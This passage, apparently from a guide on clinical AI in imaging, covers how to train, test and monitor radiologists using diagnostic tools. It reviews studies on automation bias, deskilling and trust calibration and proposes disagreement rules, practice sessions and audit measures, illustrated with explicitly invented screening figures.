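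2. Write one line of reasons, whichever opinion wins. "Alert left upper breast: crossing vessels, unchanged since 2023" is enough. So is "Changed to recall: calcifications at the mark, overlooked at first". If only those who overrule the tool have to write something, agreeing becomes the quick way out. "The tool found nothing" is not a reason, because it describes no feature of the image.

3. Send defined cases to a second reader, who reads the images before seeing either opinion. The department might choose alerts with very high scores that the first reader wants to dismiss, suspicions that the first reader wants to drop without new evidence from the image, and any disagreement about a condition that needs treatment the same day.

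4. Never let silence from the tool close the search. The reader completes the usual search whether or not there is an alert, and continues it after finding a marked lesion, since there may be another without a mark. The English readers, who found far fewer of the cancers their tool had missed, are the best reason for this step.

No study has tested the whole rule. Fogliato and colleagues propose asking for written reasons or a second radiologist when a radiologist disagrees with the tool on a critical finding and the tool's confidence is far from its threshold, but they tested neither measure. They warn that in earlier experiments, measures that forced people to think harder made them less willing to work with the tool. AuntMinnieEurope reports similar advice from Pesapane's team, which favours reading the image first without the tool and keeping a written record of that reading.

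The third step adds the most work, so a department should estimate how much before adopting it. In the invented screening round, 60 of the 10,000 women have cancer, and the tool flags 1,045 women. Suppose the reader, working alone, would recall 48 women with cancer and 500 without, and the tool also flags 43 of those 48 and 80 of those 500. The reader and the tool then disagree about 1,347 women.

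| Disagreements that go to a second reader | Second readings | Cancers among them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,347 | 13 |
| Only alerts that the reader would dismiss | 922 | 8 |
| Only dismissed alerts with a score of 90 or more | 616 | 6 |

At 50 examinations a day, the broadest version adds about seven second readings and the narrowest about three. The narrowest version still covers six of the eight cancers that the reader would otherwise have dismissed, though a second reader would not recognise all six. It leaves out the 425 women about whom only the reader was suspicious, five of whom have cancer. These women need a second reader only if the first does not recall them, so the rule covers suspicions that a reader wants to drop.

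A programme with double reading can add these cases to its arbitration meetings. A radiologist working alone at night may have no one to ask, so the department should decide in advance which disagreements can wait until morning and which justify calling a colleague at home. The written reasons also form a log of disagreements, which the department can compare with later diagnoses, using its own results to tighten or relax the cut-off of 90.

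## Designing and running the training

Even with rules about reading order and disagreement, clinicians have to make the judgment themselves, and training has to prepare them to do so. There is more published advice on what to teach than evidence on which teaching works.

### What clinicians need to learn

*Teaching AI for Radiology Applications* (Kitamura, Kline and colleagues, 2025) is a syllabus written for four American societies in medical imaging. It has separate lists for people who use AI tools, buy them, advise their developers or develop them. Users should know which uses a tool is authorised for and how biases in the training data can reappear in its output. They should also know that a new scanner, imaging protocol or group of patients can suddenly make a tool less accurate, and whom to tell if this happens. The syllabus deliberately leaves the teaching method open, so a course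 could cover every item in lectures without trainees reading any images.

Wu, Gaube and colleagues (2026), in *Training Radiologists for an AI-Augmented Future*, worry more about how trainees first learn to read images. According to HealthManagement.org's *Radiology Training Faces an AI Skills Shift*, which summarises their article, they warn of "never-skilling", in which residents fail to develop a skill because a tool has always done that part of the work. Residents may also learn the tool's errors as if they were facts about disease. The article recommends that junior trainees read images before seeing the output where feasible, and that programmes compare trainees' performance with and without AI.

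Kay Wu argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (2026) that trainees should see AI fail and discuss the cases, because a single lecture on how an algorithm works won't teach them when to trust it. Some hospitals have many AI tools and others have few or none, so radiologists need to be able to work safely with or without them. Never-skilling, where trainees who rely on AI fail to develop skills in the first place, is still mostly a prediction, and Wu lists the effect of AI on trainees' independence among the questions that need study.

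Pesapane, the Milan breast radiologist, proposes nine competencies, most of them habits. Readers should form an opinion before looking at the tool's output, write a line each time they disagree with it, notice when they are reading faster, and explain their disagreements openly in meetings. They should treat a heatmap as a prompt to look again. They should also know the difference between a score and a probability, ask which patients and machines the training data came from, expect performance to vary between places and over time, and be able to answer a patient who asks whether a computer read her mammogram.

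One of these habits is hard to practise alone. Pesapane says that readers can't feel automation bias in themselves, so they may not notice that they have sped up. A trainer can show them their reading times from the workstation, separately for images with and without an alert. Reading faster isn't always a mistake. Radiologists in the German screening programme spent about half as long on mammograms that the tool had tagged as normal, and nearly all of those women were healthy. The times become useful when the trainer shows them alongside cancers that the tool missed.

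All three lists are expert opinion, and all three require users to know what a tool is for and how it fails. Wu and Pesapane also want users to read the image before seeing the tool's output. Pesapane wants to protect the reader from anchoring, on which the evidence is mixed. Wu wants trainees to get enough practice at reading images, which would be a reason to read first even if the order didn't affect immediate accuracy.

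Guidance for other professions is less specific. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence-assisted medical imaging education* describes British recommendations that postgraduate radiography courses cover data science, ethics, and how to use and evaluate AI tools. Radiographers and nurses who take the images also need the practical training in image quality described earlier. *Responsible AI practice and AI education are central to AI implementation*, a 2023 review covering all imaging professions in Europe, found that most AI teaching took place outside formal degrees, in occasional courses for working staff. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* reports that the European Society of Radiology recommends teaching AI at every stage from medical school onwards, but that programmes lack consensus on which competencies to teach.

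### General knowledge and training on one tool

A general course can teach what a threshold is, why most alerts in screening are false, and how a change of scanner can make a model less accurate. This knowledge applies to every tool and changes slowly. But readers won't learn from such a course that the tool on their workstation often marks crossing vessels or tends to miss distorted tissue in dense breasts. Those facts apply to one version of one product at one threshold, and an update can make them false.

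Many courses have taught only the general part. *Training opportunities of artificial intelligence (AI) in radiology*, a 2021 review, found that most programmes taught the basics of AI passively, and it called for exercises with real applications. Some newer courses combine the two. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked with a chatbot built for the exercise.

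Clinicians need a tool to practise on and someone who knows it. *Radiology AI training and assessment* points out that Britain has few radiologists with AI experience and that access to tools differs between its training regions. A hospital without a given tool can still teach the general part of the training and have clinicians practise judging saved outputs from another hospital. Its staff will need the facts about their own tool when they get one.

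### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias and override an output. An organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Imaging tools generally count as high-risk if a notified body has to assess them.

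These duties do not yet apply to imaging tools. They were due to start in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices, but amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review that month, gives the new date for these products as 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed that most of these rules should not apply directly to medical devices, so the duties may not start in their present form.

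More broadly, Article 4 of the Act has since February 2025 required organisations that supply or use AI to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff know enough about it for their work. The original article did not prescribe hours, a syllabus or an examination. The Commission's draft of the 2026 amendments proposed replacing this duty with a requirement that governments and the Commission encourage such training. A hospital should therefore check the final wording of Article 4 before planning around the 2025 version. Separate rules for medical devices require manufacturers to state in their instructions any special training that users need.

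US federal law has no general requirement to train clinicians on imaging AI. For mammography, federal rules require eight hours of training before a doctor independently reads images from a new type of machine, such as one for tomosynthesis. Software that scores existing images does not count as a new type of mammography, so a radiologist can legally start using it without any training.

### What trials of preparation have found

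Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues tested two short tutorials on 20 Dutch radiologists and residents (*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, 2024). The tutorials explained a tool that marked lung nodules on CT scans and labelled each one benign or malignant. Both used three scans to show an obvious cancer, false marks and missed nodules. Half of the readers only followed the explanation, while the others also answered four questions about the tool and received feedback.

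Both tutorials improved readers' understanding of the tool. Each reader then assessed seven scans, first alone and then with the tool's output. Out of 140 assessments, readers changed the number of nodules in 27, the estimated chance of cancer in 32 and the follow-up advice in 12. These numbers did not differ significantly between the two tutorials, but Ewals and colleagues had planned the study to detect a difference as large as 30% versus 10%, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The study also had no group without a tutorial.

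Counting changes doesn't show whether readers changed their minds when they should have. All seven scans came from patients with lung cancer, and the tool found at least one real nodule on each, so readers never saw a scan on which it had missed every nodule. Their confidence in the nodules they had found changed in 82 of the 140 assessments, usually upwards, and they became more confident much more often than they changed an answer.

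A tutorial has to explain the display because the tool's labels can mislead. When the tool called a nodule malignant with "high" confidence, the chance of malignancy was only 38%. The screen gave that figure, but a reader who glanced only at the bar graph beside it would have seen a high reading.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, studied a model that performed well on its laboratory test images and badly on images from a hospital. In 2021, 94 radiographers and radiography students each looked for disease on three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, drawn at random from a set of 21. They saw the model's heatmap for each image and then its diagnosis for the examination. The model was right on only 12 of the 21. Its help improved accuracy except when the model was wrong or when students looked at examinations with disease. Participants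 trusted the model less at the end than at the start.

The researchers never told participants the correct diagnoses, so the lower trust does not show that participants learned successfully. They could lose trust only if an output looked wrong to them, and a student may not recognise a wrong output. Three examinations are also far too few to learn how often a tool fails. If every set of three was equally likely, about one participant in six saw no wrong diagnoses from the model, and about one in 16 saw only wrong ones. The study measured reactions to a poor model and did not test a training method.

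In Japan, Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested a much simpler measure: asking physicians whether they thought an AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses contained the correct one. Twenty physicians read 20 written cases, without images, each with such a list, and half of the lists contained the correct diagnosis. The ten physicians who had to answer this question for each case diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the other ten, a difference that could be due to chance.

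The physicians who had to judge the lists were bad at spotting the faulty ones.

| The list | Physicians said it contained the diagnosis | Physicians said it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Contained the correct diagnosis | 87 | 13 |
| Did not contain it | 64 | 36 |

The physicians accepted 64 of the 100 faulty lists. When they judged a list correctly, they diagnosed 54.5% of the cases correctly, compared with 20.8% when they misjudged it. That gap doesn't prove that judging the list well leads to better diagnoses, since someone who already knows the diagnosis can easily see whether it is on the list. The physicians were prompted to be critical but weren't told where the system tended to fail, and they had three minutes per case and no feedback.

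Feedback on personal performance seems a natural remedy, because Martin found that radiologists who judged their own accuracy well gained the most from a tool. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested such feedback with prostate MRI in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*. Clinicians first diagnosed scans alone, then revised their answers after seeing a model's prediction. After a break, the researchers showed them how accurate they had been alone, how accurate the model had been, and how accurate they had been with its help. The clinicians then read scans with the prediction visible from the start.

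The clinicians did better with the model than alone, but worse than the model by itself because they didn't follow it often enough. The feedback did not significantly improve their accuracy. They followed the model more in the second round, but the reading order had changed along with the feedback, so either could be the reason. The feedback was also an overall result, so readers could learn from it that the model is better on average, but not when to follow it over their own judgment. Separate feedback for each kind of case might help more, but this study did not test that.

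### Bias that survives a 20-hour course

The trial whose participants had the most training used a language model and written cases. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

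The physicians had 75 minutes for six cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive advice with serious errors in three of the six cases, while the others received advice without errors. Three assessors marked the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

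| | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points lower |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points lower |

The loss in reasoning was statistically clear, with an uncertainty range of 8.3 to 19.7 points. The averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the whole loss came from the other three, where it would have averaged about 28 points.

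Because every participant had taken the course, the trial shows that bias can persist after training, but not whether training reduced it. To measure that, researchers would also have to give sound and faulty advice to untrained physicians. If faulty advice lowered untrained physicians' scores by 25 points and trained physicians' scores by 14, the course would have prevented 11 points of harm. If both groups lost 14, it would have prevented none. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 participants, can't show whether training helps either, because it also enrolled only trained physicians.

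The size of the loss may also differ for images. A doctor can check a written argument against the facts of the case line by line, while an imaging tool may show only a box and a number, but fluent text can make a wrong answer persuasive in a way that a box can't. Even so, a hospital has reason to treat a certificate from a general AI course as weak evidence that someone can resist a wrong output. Qazi and colleagues later found that accuracy reminders and case signals gave further help to physicians who had already had AI training, so a department can combine training with changes to the display.

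### A programme for one tool

The programme below follows from these findings, but nobody has tested it as a whole. The case numbers are suggestions for a screening mammography tool, and the expected results are based on the invented screening round described earlier.

1. Measure each reader without the tool. The reader assesses 30 past examinations, half of them with cancer, and records the location of each finding and a confidence rating. This is too few to grade anyone. A reader who finds 12 of the 15 cancers could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 55% to 93%. But the trainer can see what kind of mistake the reader makes, such as overlooking distorted tissue or being very sure of wrong answers, and choose practice cases to match.

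2. Give readers the facts about the tool on one page. The page should state the intended use and the patients it excludes, the version and threshold, how often a local alert means cancer, how many cancers get no alert, and whom to call when something seems wrong. It should also show two or three typical false alerts and misses. When Cai and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists for *"Hello AI"* (2019), the pathologists wanted this kind of general information about a model's strengths, weaknesses and purpose, as well as reasons for single outputs.

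3. Practise on saved cases with feedback after each one. The sample session below covers this step.

4. Supervise the first two weeks of real use. The supervisor reviews every disagreement and a random sample of the cases on which the reader and the tool agreed, because over-trust looks like agreement. At 50 examinations a day, a reader will see about 52 alerts in those two weeks, of which two or three will be cancers. The chance that the reader will not meet a single cancer that the tool missed is about 64%. Real use therefore teaches people about false alerts quickly and about misses hardly at all, which is why the third step has to cover misses.

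5. Repeat part of the practice after an update, a change of threshold or the arrival of a new machine. After an update, fifteen cases may be enough for the side-by-side comparison of versions described earlier. Readers also need a new page of facts, and the trainer should collect the old one.

Senior staff should go through the same steps. Wu notes that trainees learn by watching their teachers, and a resident who sees a consultant accept every output will probably do the same, whatever the course taught. Residents also need to do some ordinary work without the tool throughout their training, so that they learn to check it.

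### A sample session

The session takes about two hours, with 40 cases at two and a half minutes each and 20 minutes for discussion. For each case, the reader first records an answer and a confidence rating. The reader then sees the tool's output, makes a final decision, and names the feature of the image that supports it. Finally, the screen shows the diagnosis, the location of any cancer, and whether the tool was right. If the clinic shows the output from the start of every reading, the last 20 cases should do the same, to match how readers will work.

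| Kind of case | Cases | With cancer | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with a clear and correct output | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| Borderline, with a score near the threshold | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Poor-quality image, no alert | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear but wrong output | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 16 | 14 |

The 18 ordinary cases show readers the tool working well. Six show cancers that triggered an alert, and 12 are from healthy women and triggered none. Four of the borderline cases score just above the threshold and four just below, to show how little separates them. For all four poor images, the right decision is to ask for a new image, even though the tool's answer happens to be correct for three of them.

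The ten wrong outputs are six missed cancers and four false alerts. In the screening round, a reader would need about 133 working days to see six cancers that the tool failed to flag, but sees about five false alerts every day. Practice time is best used on the errors that readers rarely see at work. Some of the missed cancers should be obvious and others faint, because readers may find it harder to trust their own judgment over the tool's when a cancer is faint. In *Upskilling or deskilling*, eight radiology residents scored chest X-rays with and without AI, and they resisted the AI's errors only when those errors were above a certain size.

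Besides the outcome, feedback on borderline cases should include how many of 100 women with the same score and risk would have cancer, and whether the decision was reasonable given what the reader knew. A woman with a 2% chance of cancer may turn out to have it, but that doesn't make sending her home a bad decision. A reader who is told only that the decision was "wrong" may start recalling everyone with a similar score.

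At the end, each reader sees how the output changed their answers. Suppose a reader got 28 cases right alone and 30 with the tool. They may have corrected seven mistakes with the tool's help but given up five correct answers. The trainer should go through those five again with the reader, asking what they saw the first time and why it no longer seemed convincing.

The mix of training cases has to change with the field. An eye clinic whose tool rejects a fifth of its photographs, or accepts many that it should reject, needs more than four poor images among its training cases. In ultrasound, saved clips can teach clinicians to judge an output, but not to keep moving the probe after the software has approved a view.

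### Why the share of errors matters

If every output in a practice session is right, a reader who copies the tool gets every case right. Someone who has stopped looking at the images gets the same feedback as someone who checks each one carefully, and both leave trusting the tool more than the cases can justify. A tool that is wrong on a quarter of cases would still get ten in a row right about once in 18 attempts.

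In both Dratsch's experiment and the aneurysm study, readers saw only correct outputs when they were introduced to the tool, as they would in a manufacturer's demonstration that shows only successes. Neither experiment had a group that saw errors during the introduction, so the results can't show how much seeing them would have helped.

Too many errors could do the opposite. If the tool were wrong on 30 of 40 cases, a reader could score 75% by contradicting it every time, and might take that habit back to the clinic. In the sample session, copying the tool leads to the right decision in 23 cases and contradicting it in 13, so neither shortcut works and readers have to look at the image. No study here has compared different shares of errors, and 14 errors in 40 cases is a judgment that a department should revise if its readers start to reject correct outputs.

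Even a balanced session gives a false picture of how common errors are. Eight of its 14 alerts mark cancers, compared with one in 20 in the screening round. Eight of its 26 images without an alert also show cancer, compared with one in 1,000. A reader who came to expect that many missed cancers might recall an extra 1% of the women without an alert. In the screening round, that would mean about 90 more recalls to find at most nine cancers. The trainer should tell readers before they start that the session deliberately includes more errors than usual, and show them the clinic's real figures again before they leave.

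Teaching from a tool's failures is an old idea for this field. Radiology Business quotes an early proposal by the radiologists Tajmir and Alkasab for standard teaching cases, some that tools handle well and some that they handle badly. Hodder, a medical student who contributed to an article for the American College of Radiology, suggests that hospitals build libraries of AI misreadings. In her example, residents review scans that a tool has flagged for bleeding around the brain, say whether they agree and explain why.

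That exercise covers only false alerts, because every scan in it has a flag. A library built from logged disagreements has a similar gap, since it contains only errors that a reader noticed at the time. To find abnormalities that both the reader and the tool missed, the department has to search later diagnoses and go back to the earlier images. It should also save the tool's original score and heatmap, because readers might notice that an invented score doesn't fit the heatmap.

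## Testing clinicians and monitoring their work with the tool

Readers can finish a practice session and still follow the tool's next wrong output at work. To find out whether the training had any effect, a department has to test readers on cases with a known diagnosis and compare their decisions before and after they see the tool's output. It then has to keep checking, because both the tool and the readers' habits will change.

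### Two rates that accuracy can hide

The correction rate measures how well readers use right advice. It covers the cases that a reader first got wrong and the tool got right:

correction rate = errors corrected ÷ initial errors on which the output was right

The resistance rate measures how well readers withstand wrong advice. It covers the cases that a reader first got right and the tool got wrong:

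resistance rate = right decisions kept ÷ right initial decisions on which the output was wrong

A low correction rate is a sign of under-trust, and a low resistance rate is a sign of over-trust. Neither rate includes cases where the reader and the tool agreed from the start, because the output gave the reader no reason to change their answer.

In this invented example, two readers take the same test of 40 cases. The tool is right on 26 and wrong on 14.

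| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the output | 28 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Initial errors corrected after a right output | 7 of 9 (78%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Right decisions kept after a wrong output | 6 of 11 (55%) | 11 of 11 (100%) |
| Right after seeing the output | 30 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Both readers improve from 28 to 30, but they need opposite kinds of practice because Reader A follows the tool too readily and Reader B nearly ignores it.

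The two readers would also perform differently at work. If each reader alone would recall 500 healthy women and 48 of the 60 women with cancer in the invented screening round, then at the rates in the table, Reader A would find 52 cancers with the tool and recall about 590 healthy women. Reader B would find 50 and recall about 410. In practice, readers may dismiss false alerts easily and still be reassured when no alert appears, so a department should calculate the resistance rate separately for false alerts and for cancers the tool misses.

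In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians on written questions about skin disease. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model was right, the physicians corrected 110 of 171 errors (64%), but when it was wrong, they kept only 31 of 48 correct answers (65%).

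Physicians' correction rate was higher when they thought at least one source supported the model's answer (77%, compared with 34% when they thought none did), but their resistance rate was lower (35%, compared with 92%). The 35% comes from only 23 decisions, and the study used no images, so the figures are weak evidence about radiologists. But they show how making advice more convincing can raise average accuracy while making wrong advice harder to resist.

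A test needs correct outputs from the tool as well as incorrect ones. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which rejecting correct advice was the more common failure.

Asking readers how much they trust the tool does not replace measuring the two rates. Someone who tossed a coin at every disagreement would average 50% on both and could honestly report moderate trust. Confidence is also a poor guide, since the Romanian residents described earlier became more confident far more often than they became more accurate.

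### Building the test set

The set below would suit a screening mammography tool. It takes about two hours at 90 seconds a case, which a department could split into two sittings. The numbers are suggestions that no study has tested.

| Kind of case | Cases | Tool wrong | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, easy to read | 14 | 0 | The diagnosis |
| Ordinary, but often misread by people | 20 | 0 | The diagnosis |
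| Borderline score | 14 | 5 | Any action that experts accepted beforehand |
| Poor-quality image | 8 | 3 | Asking for a new image |
| Clear but wrong output | 24 | 24 | The diagnosis |
| Total | 80 | 32 | |

The test includes 20 cases that people often misread in order to measure the correction rate, because a reader who gets nearly every easy case right leaves the tool almost nothing to correct. A department can find suitable cases in its double-reading records by looking for cancers that one reader missed and the tool flagged. Of the 24 wrong outputs, 12 should be cancers the tool didn't flag and 12 should be false alerts.

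The test should use real outputs saved from the version of the tool now in use. The cases must be new to the clinicians, who should get no feedback until the end because it would train them during the test.

Readers often do better on a second test because they know what to expect. To separate this from the effect of training, the department can make two versions of the test. Half the readers take version A before the training and version B after it, and the others take them in the reverse order. The department can also test some readers at the same times as the rest but delay their training until after the second test. If these readers improve as much as the others, the training probably wasn't the reason for the improvement.

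If the clinic normally shows the tool's output from the start, the department can get readers' first decisions by having them assess the same cases without the tool several weeks earlier. This matches their usual work more closely than asking for a first answer just before showing the output, but some decisions would have changed between the two readings even without the tool.

### Who decides what the right answer is

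For a mammogram, the reference standard can be a biopsy or at least two years' follow-up. Some diagnoses have no such test, so researchers rely on experts' opinions. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show how much the choice of experts can matter.

Researchers had 51 Hungarian high-school students judge whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, a wearing down of the joint. Each student judged the images with and without a model's help, at least four weeks apart and in random order. The X-rays came from a public archive, and the researchers had trained the model on other images and labels from the same archive. They chose the 50 images so that the model agreed with the archive's labels on 35 of them.

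The model's help raised the students' accuracy against those labels from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. A panel of one radiologist and two residents then graded the same images without seeing the labels or the model's output. The panel placed 23 of the 50 in an indeterminate grade between healthy and diseased. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis, though two secondary analyses found a small benefit. Answering "osteoarthritis" for all 27 would have scored 77.8%.

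Most of the original gain came from the 23 indeterminate images, where the model had moved students towards the archive's label. On the other 27 images, the benefit was unclear with both the archive's labels and the changed ones, so dropping the indeterminate images mattered more than changing the labels on the rest. The benefit was also unclear when Baltay and colleagues kept all 50 images and counted the indeterminate ones either all as healthy or all as diseased.

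The choice of how to count indeterminate images also changed the kind of over-trust the study found, even though the students' decisions were the same. If these images counted as healthy, students had accepted 354 wrong outputs, of which 247 were false alerts. If they counted as diseased, students had accepted 533 wrong outputs, all of which were cases of missed disease.

The students were not clinicians, so the size of their benefit doesn't show how much a radiologist would gain. Agreement within the panel was also low, with a kappa of 0.18 across the five grades and 0.38 for healthy versus diseased, where 0 is chance agreement. The panel's grades may therefore have been no more accurate than the archive's. The study still shows that a conclusion about readers can depend on the reference standard.

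If a local test needs an expert panel, at least three experts should grade each image independently, without seeing the tool's output, and the department should report how often they agreed. Images they can't agree on belong with the borderline cases and should not count towards either rate. The labels used to train the tool are a poor standard, because a reader who copies the tool's mistakes may be marked correct.

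### How many cases are enough

A reader who resists 10 of 14 wrong outputs has a resistance rate of 71%. With so few cases, the reader's true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 88% (95% interval), and this range narrows slowly as cases are added.

| Wrong outputs resisted | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 14 | 71% | 45% to 88% |
| 20 of 28 | 71% | 53% to 85% |
| 40 of 56 | 71% | 59% to 82% |
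| 80 of 112 | 71% | 62% to 79% |

The estimate is even less certain than this, because a wrong output counts only if the reader's decision was right before they saw the output. Reader A saw 14 wrong outputs, but only 11 counted. Reader A kept the right decision in 6 of those 11 cases, which is compatible with a true rate between 28% and 79%.

Pass marks are therefore risky. If a department required readers to resist at least 10 of 14 wrong outputs, someone who resists 60% of them in the long run would pass 28% of the time, and someone who resists 80% would fail 13% of the time.

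Pooling ten readers' results gives a better estimate for the group, but 140 answers about the same 14 images are less informative than answers about 140 different images. If three of the 14 happen to be unusually hard, most readers will get them wrong. A department that wants to know whether its training works should add cases as well as readers, perhaps by sharing a test set with other hospitals that use the same version of the tool.

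### Monitoring everyday work

A test shows what clinicians can do when they know someone is assessing them. To learn what happens in routine work, the department has to use its own records, because individual clinicians can't see the tool's overall performance.

*Augmentation or erosion?* gives an example from outside imaging. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. In a 2021 study of 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen its alerts one patient at a time, so they had no way to count the cases it missed.

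An imaging department could monitor the following figures. The timetable is a suggestion.

| What to record | When to review it | What a change might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examinations with an alert | Weekly | An update, a new machine or different patients |
| Ungradable images, by room and camera | Weekly | A dirty lens, poor lighting or untrained staff |
| Alerts dismissed and suspicions dropped, by reader | Monthly | More or less trust in the tool, justified or not |
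| Reading time with and without an alert, by reader | Monthly | A shorter search when no alert appears |
| Biopsy results and cancers found later | Every six months | Which decisions were mistakes |

The alert rate is useful because it can be calculated without waiting for diagnoses and can reveal a problem within days. In the invented screening round, the tool flags 10.45% of examinations. A clinic that reads 1,000 a week should therefore expect about 105 alerts, and with chance variation alone the number would fall between about 85 and 124 in 19 weeks out of 20. A week with 150 alerts needs an explanation. A normal number doesn't prove that the tool is working properly, since it can miss more cancers and raise more false alerts at the same time.

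Agreement rates are much harder to interpret. Suppose two readers each see the round's 1,045 alerts, 51 of which are cancers, and each dismisses 900, but one dismisses four cancers and the other 14. Both override 86% of the alerts, and only the later diagnoses show that one reader needs help. The fall in rejected alerts in the hospital system with the embolism tool, described earlier, was ambiguous for the same reason.

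Agreement on images without an alert is even less informative, because a careful reader and one who had stopped looking would both agree with the tool on nearly all of them. The difference shows only in the cancers that the tool missed. Someone who reads 11,000 mammograms a year sees about ten of these, and finding five of the ten would be compatible with a true detection rate between 24% and 76%. Judging one reader this way could take years, so the department should pool its readers' results and use tests to assess individuals.

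An unusual figure is a reason to ask questions, not to discipline someone. The reader who dismisses the most alerts may mainly read images from patients with surgical scars, which the tool often marks. Staff who expect a penalty for a high override rate can avoid it by agreeing with the tool. *Augmentation or erosion?* also proposes override rates and audits of unaided skill as safety indicators, but presents this as its author's own suggestion, which still needs testing.

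The department needs to test each update before using it on patients. It can keep a few hundred past images with confirmed diagnoses and run them through the new version while the old one is still in use. Staff then look at every image that only one of the two versions flags. For a month after the switch, they can compare the alert rate each day with the rate they expected from the saved images.

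### Auditing the disagreement log

The line of reasons that readers write when they disagree with the tool becomes useful once the diagnosis is known. An audit every six months could take these steps:

1. Match the log with biopsy results, later screening rounds and, if possible, a cancer registry, which also records diagnoses made at other hospitals. Repeat the match for older entries, because a cancer may take two years to appear.

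2. Collect every dismissed alert and dropped suspicion that turned out to be cancer. Mix these images with about three times as many from women who stayed healthy.

3. Ask a reader who wasn't involved to assess the mixture without knowing the outcomes. Anyone who already knows where a cancer appeared will tend to think it was obvious on the earlier image.

4. Compare that assessment with the written reason. "Crossing vessels, unchanged since 2023" may have been a sensible judgment that proved wrong. If the earlier image was never opened, the department has found a habit it can correct.

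5. Look for repetition. Several false alerts on the same kind of scar should go to the manufacturer and onto the page of facts about the tool. Several dropped suspicions of distorted tissue should become practice cases.

In the earlier example of disagreements, 13 of the 60 cancers would appear in the log, and the reader and the tool would both miss four others. As with the teaching library, only a search of later diagnoses can find those four. A random sample of cases on which the reader and the tool agreed would almost never include one, but it can show whether readers are still writing down findings of their own.

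### Whether using a tool weakens unaided skill

None of these checks measures how well readers would perform if the tool were switched off. The most direct evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some tools draw a box around suspected ones on the live picture. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

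Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using such a tool in late 2021. The tool was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those done on "off" days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5.

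A loss of skill is one explanation, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the tool and were less focused without it. But every centre introduced the tool, so there was no comparison group. Other things changed too. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres gave the freed appointments to patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those with the tool, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long the examinations took.

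Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not adjust fully for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for 37% of patients. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had initially been highest, as would be expected if those initial rates were high partly by chance.

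The drop is harder to interpret because doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. If the tool improves detection, as randomised trials have found, this suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that something else had lowered detection. Budzyń and colleagues instead think trials may exaggerate a tool's benefit because doctors in the comparison group have already become worse at working without it.

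The finding also may not extend to the most dangerous growths, since doctors found about six advanced adenomas per 100 examinations in both periods. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for trials.

A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI tool, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

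| Doctors | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

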